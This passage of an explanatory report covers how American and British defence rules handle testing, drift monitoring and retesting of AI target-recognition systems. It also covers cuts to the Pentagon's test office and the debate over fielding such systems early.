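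The independent test set is sequestered data, which research on the public MSTAR images lacks. It must represent operations and include examples from outside the training conditions. It must also have "no common instance" with the other sets. This is a weak safeguard because two images of the same tank from slightly different angles are separate instances, so MSTAR's standard training and test sets would satisfy the rule. The manual doesn't explicitly require testers to separate the data by vehicle, site or day.

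The independent set may contain real images, synthetic images or both. A good score on synthetic images alone would be weak evidence, but the manual requires test plans to state which data are real and which are synthetic, so readers can check which kind a score is based on.

Testers must also define what makes a test adequate. As examples, the manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and checking whether the dataset contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment. Both are good ways to detect a domain shift before it causes errors, but a programme can choose other criteria.

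Each programme sets its own performance requirements, which makes sense because an error by software that sorts images for an analyst usually does less harm than an error by a missile. But the manual doesn't specify how many vehicles or sites a test needs. It also doesn't require a system to pass separately in each condition, so a system could meet its target on average while failing in villages.

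The manual's example metrics include precision, the share of detections that are correct, but not calibration. Precision can be far lower in the field than on a test set full of targets.

Military test agencies plan and run the operational tests. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews the plans of programmes on its oversight list and decides whether those programmes can depart from the manual.

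### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, including uses outside weapons, and implements principles the ministry published in 2022. The principle on reliability calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when the system learns or is used in a new context. This addresses domain shift, since moving a system from Afghanistan to the Philippines would count as a new context even if the software stayed the same.

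JSP 936 requires defence organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Riskier projects need approval from higher up, in some cases from ministers. Like the American documents, JSP 936 sets no general accuracy threshold, so each project decides what performance is acceptable for its intended use.

### The National Academies study

The Department of the Air Force asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, whether its test centre could test AI systems under operational conditions and against realistic threats. Their 2023 study found that the Air Force's established procedures can't be applied to AI unchanged. Those procedures suit equipment whose design stays fixed after testing. A network's behaviour depends on its training data and can change when developers retrain the network or when its input images change.

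The study recommended that testing continue throughout a system's life. It also urged the Air Force to name a general or senior civilian as its champion for AI testing, with the authority to get it done. That advice still seems sound, because later rules have given testers more work and someone has to provide the staff to do it.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, lists 89 authorized civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* gives a higher starting figure of 126. By either count, the office had lost about half its posts or more by January 2026. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

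The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the 92 left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. However, Defense News reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes using a fast-track route to the field. Remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more weapons, often outside their expertise.

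A programme that leaves the oversight list still has to test under Directive 3000.09, but it loses review by an independent office that might notice if all the test vehicles stood in one field. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it didn't identify a case of this happening. Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and said the change would make the forces more efficient.

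KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes another GAO review, published in October 2026. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which helps teach staff about such duties, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

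Ten projects are a small sample of the more than 300 in development, and some were at an early stage, so the three answers can't show how often fielded systems go unmonitored. But monitoring is easier to arrange before deployment, when developers can still add a way to record images and send them back.

### What has to happen after deployment

An operator first needs a written statement of the conditions in which the system passed its tests. The manual requires a model card, a short document that describes a model's intended use, limitations and measured performance. For a radar recognizer, a useful card would list the vehicle types, angles, sensors and kinds of ground in the test. It would also give the number of vehicles and sites used for each score, because a test of one tank on one snowy field is weak evidence that the system works in snow.

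The next step is to detect when the conditions of use differ from those on the card. The directive requires that, before the senior officials approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, there be a regime for monitoring changes in the environment, the data and the way troops use the weapon. The manual calls for timely detection of data drift, a change over time in the data a system receives. A new depression angle will appear in the flight log, but a new kind of net may become apparent only through the system's errors.

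A team can look for such errors by having analysts check a random sample of the system's answers. Suppose the software names 90% of vehicles correctly and an analyst checks 20 answers a day. The analyst should find about two errors a day. If the team investigates whenever there are six or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 90 days. If accuracy falls to 60%, the team will detect the drop on 87% of days.

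This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the 20 answers should concern different vehicles. A smaller drop would take longer to detect. The team also needs to search some images in which the software found nothing, because checking its answers can't reveal the vehicles it missed. An analyst who sees only the same blurred image may also be wrong, so the team should confirm some answers with another sensor.

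When monitoring finds a problem, the system needs a safe response. The manual mentions automatic alerts, disengagement and a return to an earlier version. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing autonomous systems during development also recommends runtime assurance, which typically uses a simpler program to monitor the main software and take over if it leaves its approved limits. For a recognizer, this program could withhold the vehicle's name and pass the image to an analyst.

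The directive requires new tests after changes to a system, such as retraining or a new sensor. It also requires another senior review of a previously approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially" differ, but doesn't define "substantially". A tester might consider a ten-point drop in accuracy in a new region substantial while a programme manager considers it minor, so they should agree on a limit in advance.

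The directive's rules on retesting also focus on critical safety features, unintended attacks and outside interference. A network that stops recognizing tanks under nets might still pass in all three areas, because missing a tank isn't an unintended attack. A full retest should therefore check for missed targets as well as false alarms.

Developers often compress a network so that it fits on a drone's small computer, and the compressed version can give different answers from the original. The manual tells testers to consider this effect. The safest approach is to test the version that will run on the drone.

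### Fielding early and updating often

Supporters of faster fielding argue that a long test leaves troops without a useful system, and that opponents can change their camouflage within weeks. They add that early use provides images of conditions that no test planner thought to include. Maven's models in Ukraine began to recover only after contractors retrained them on images from the war.

Hegseth has applied this argument to defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he tells commanders in a September 2026 memo to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers are to grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Once a system has had a safety review for a particular use, the services can't order another unless a material change has made it riskier. This rule avoids needless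 work, provided officials treat retraining or a move to unfamiliar terrain as a possible material change.

A separate Pentagon plan relies even more on results from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter saying that the military will decide which systems to expand based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. Combat is realistic, but it rarely provides a full set of correct answers, because nobody may know what a destroyed vehicle was or how many others the software missed. Exercises are better for measuring accuracy because the organizers know where every vehicle stood.

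The main objection to frequent updates is that retraining can make a network worse at things it used to do well. For example, a network might recognize 96% of vehicles on grass and 30% in snow before it is retrained on snow images, and 90% on grass and 70% in snow afterward. A test on snow alone would show a 40-point gain. But if nine in ten vehicles are on grass and the rest in snow, overall accuracy would fall from 89.4% to 88%.

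In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego raised a similar concern, asking Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the directive's planned revision sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026).

Retesting can take less time than the first test. After retraining, testers can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and look for conditions in which the new one does worse. They need new flights mainly for conditions missing from the stored set. Retesting after a sensor change takes more work, because images from the old sensor can't show how the software will handle images from the new one.

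Frequent retests also make the hidden, independent test set less useful, since a programme that retrains every week would use it 52 times a year. The manual calls for this set to grow over time, which would help if the additions included new vehicles and places.

The two sides have some common ground. The directive already requires proof that developers can reprogram a system quickly, and in a separate review GAO recommended repeated rounds of testing, with testers involved early and users giving input throughout. A cautious programme could field a recognizer early as an aid to analysts, limit it to conditions in which it had passed testing, and expand its use as new test results came in. Troops would get something useful sooner, but the programme would need more testing staff than it would for a single test before deployment.
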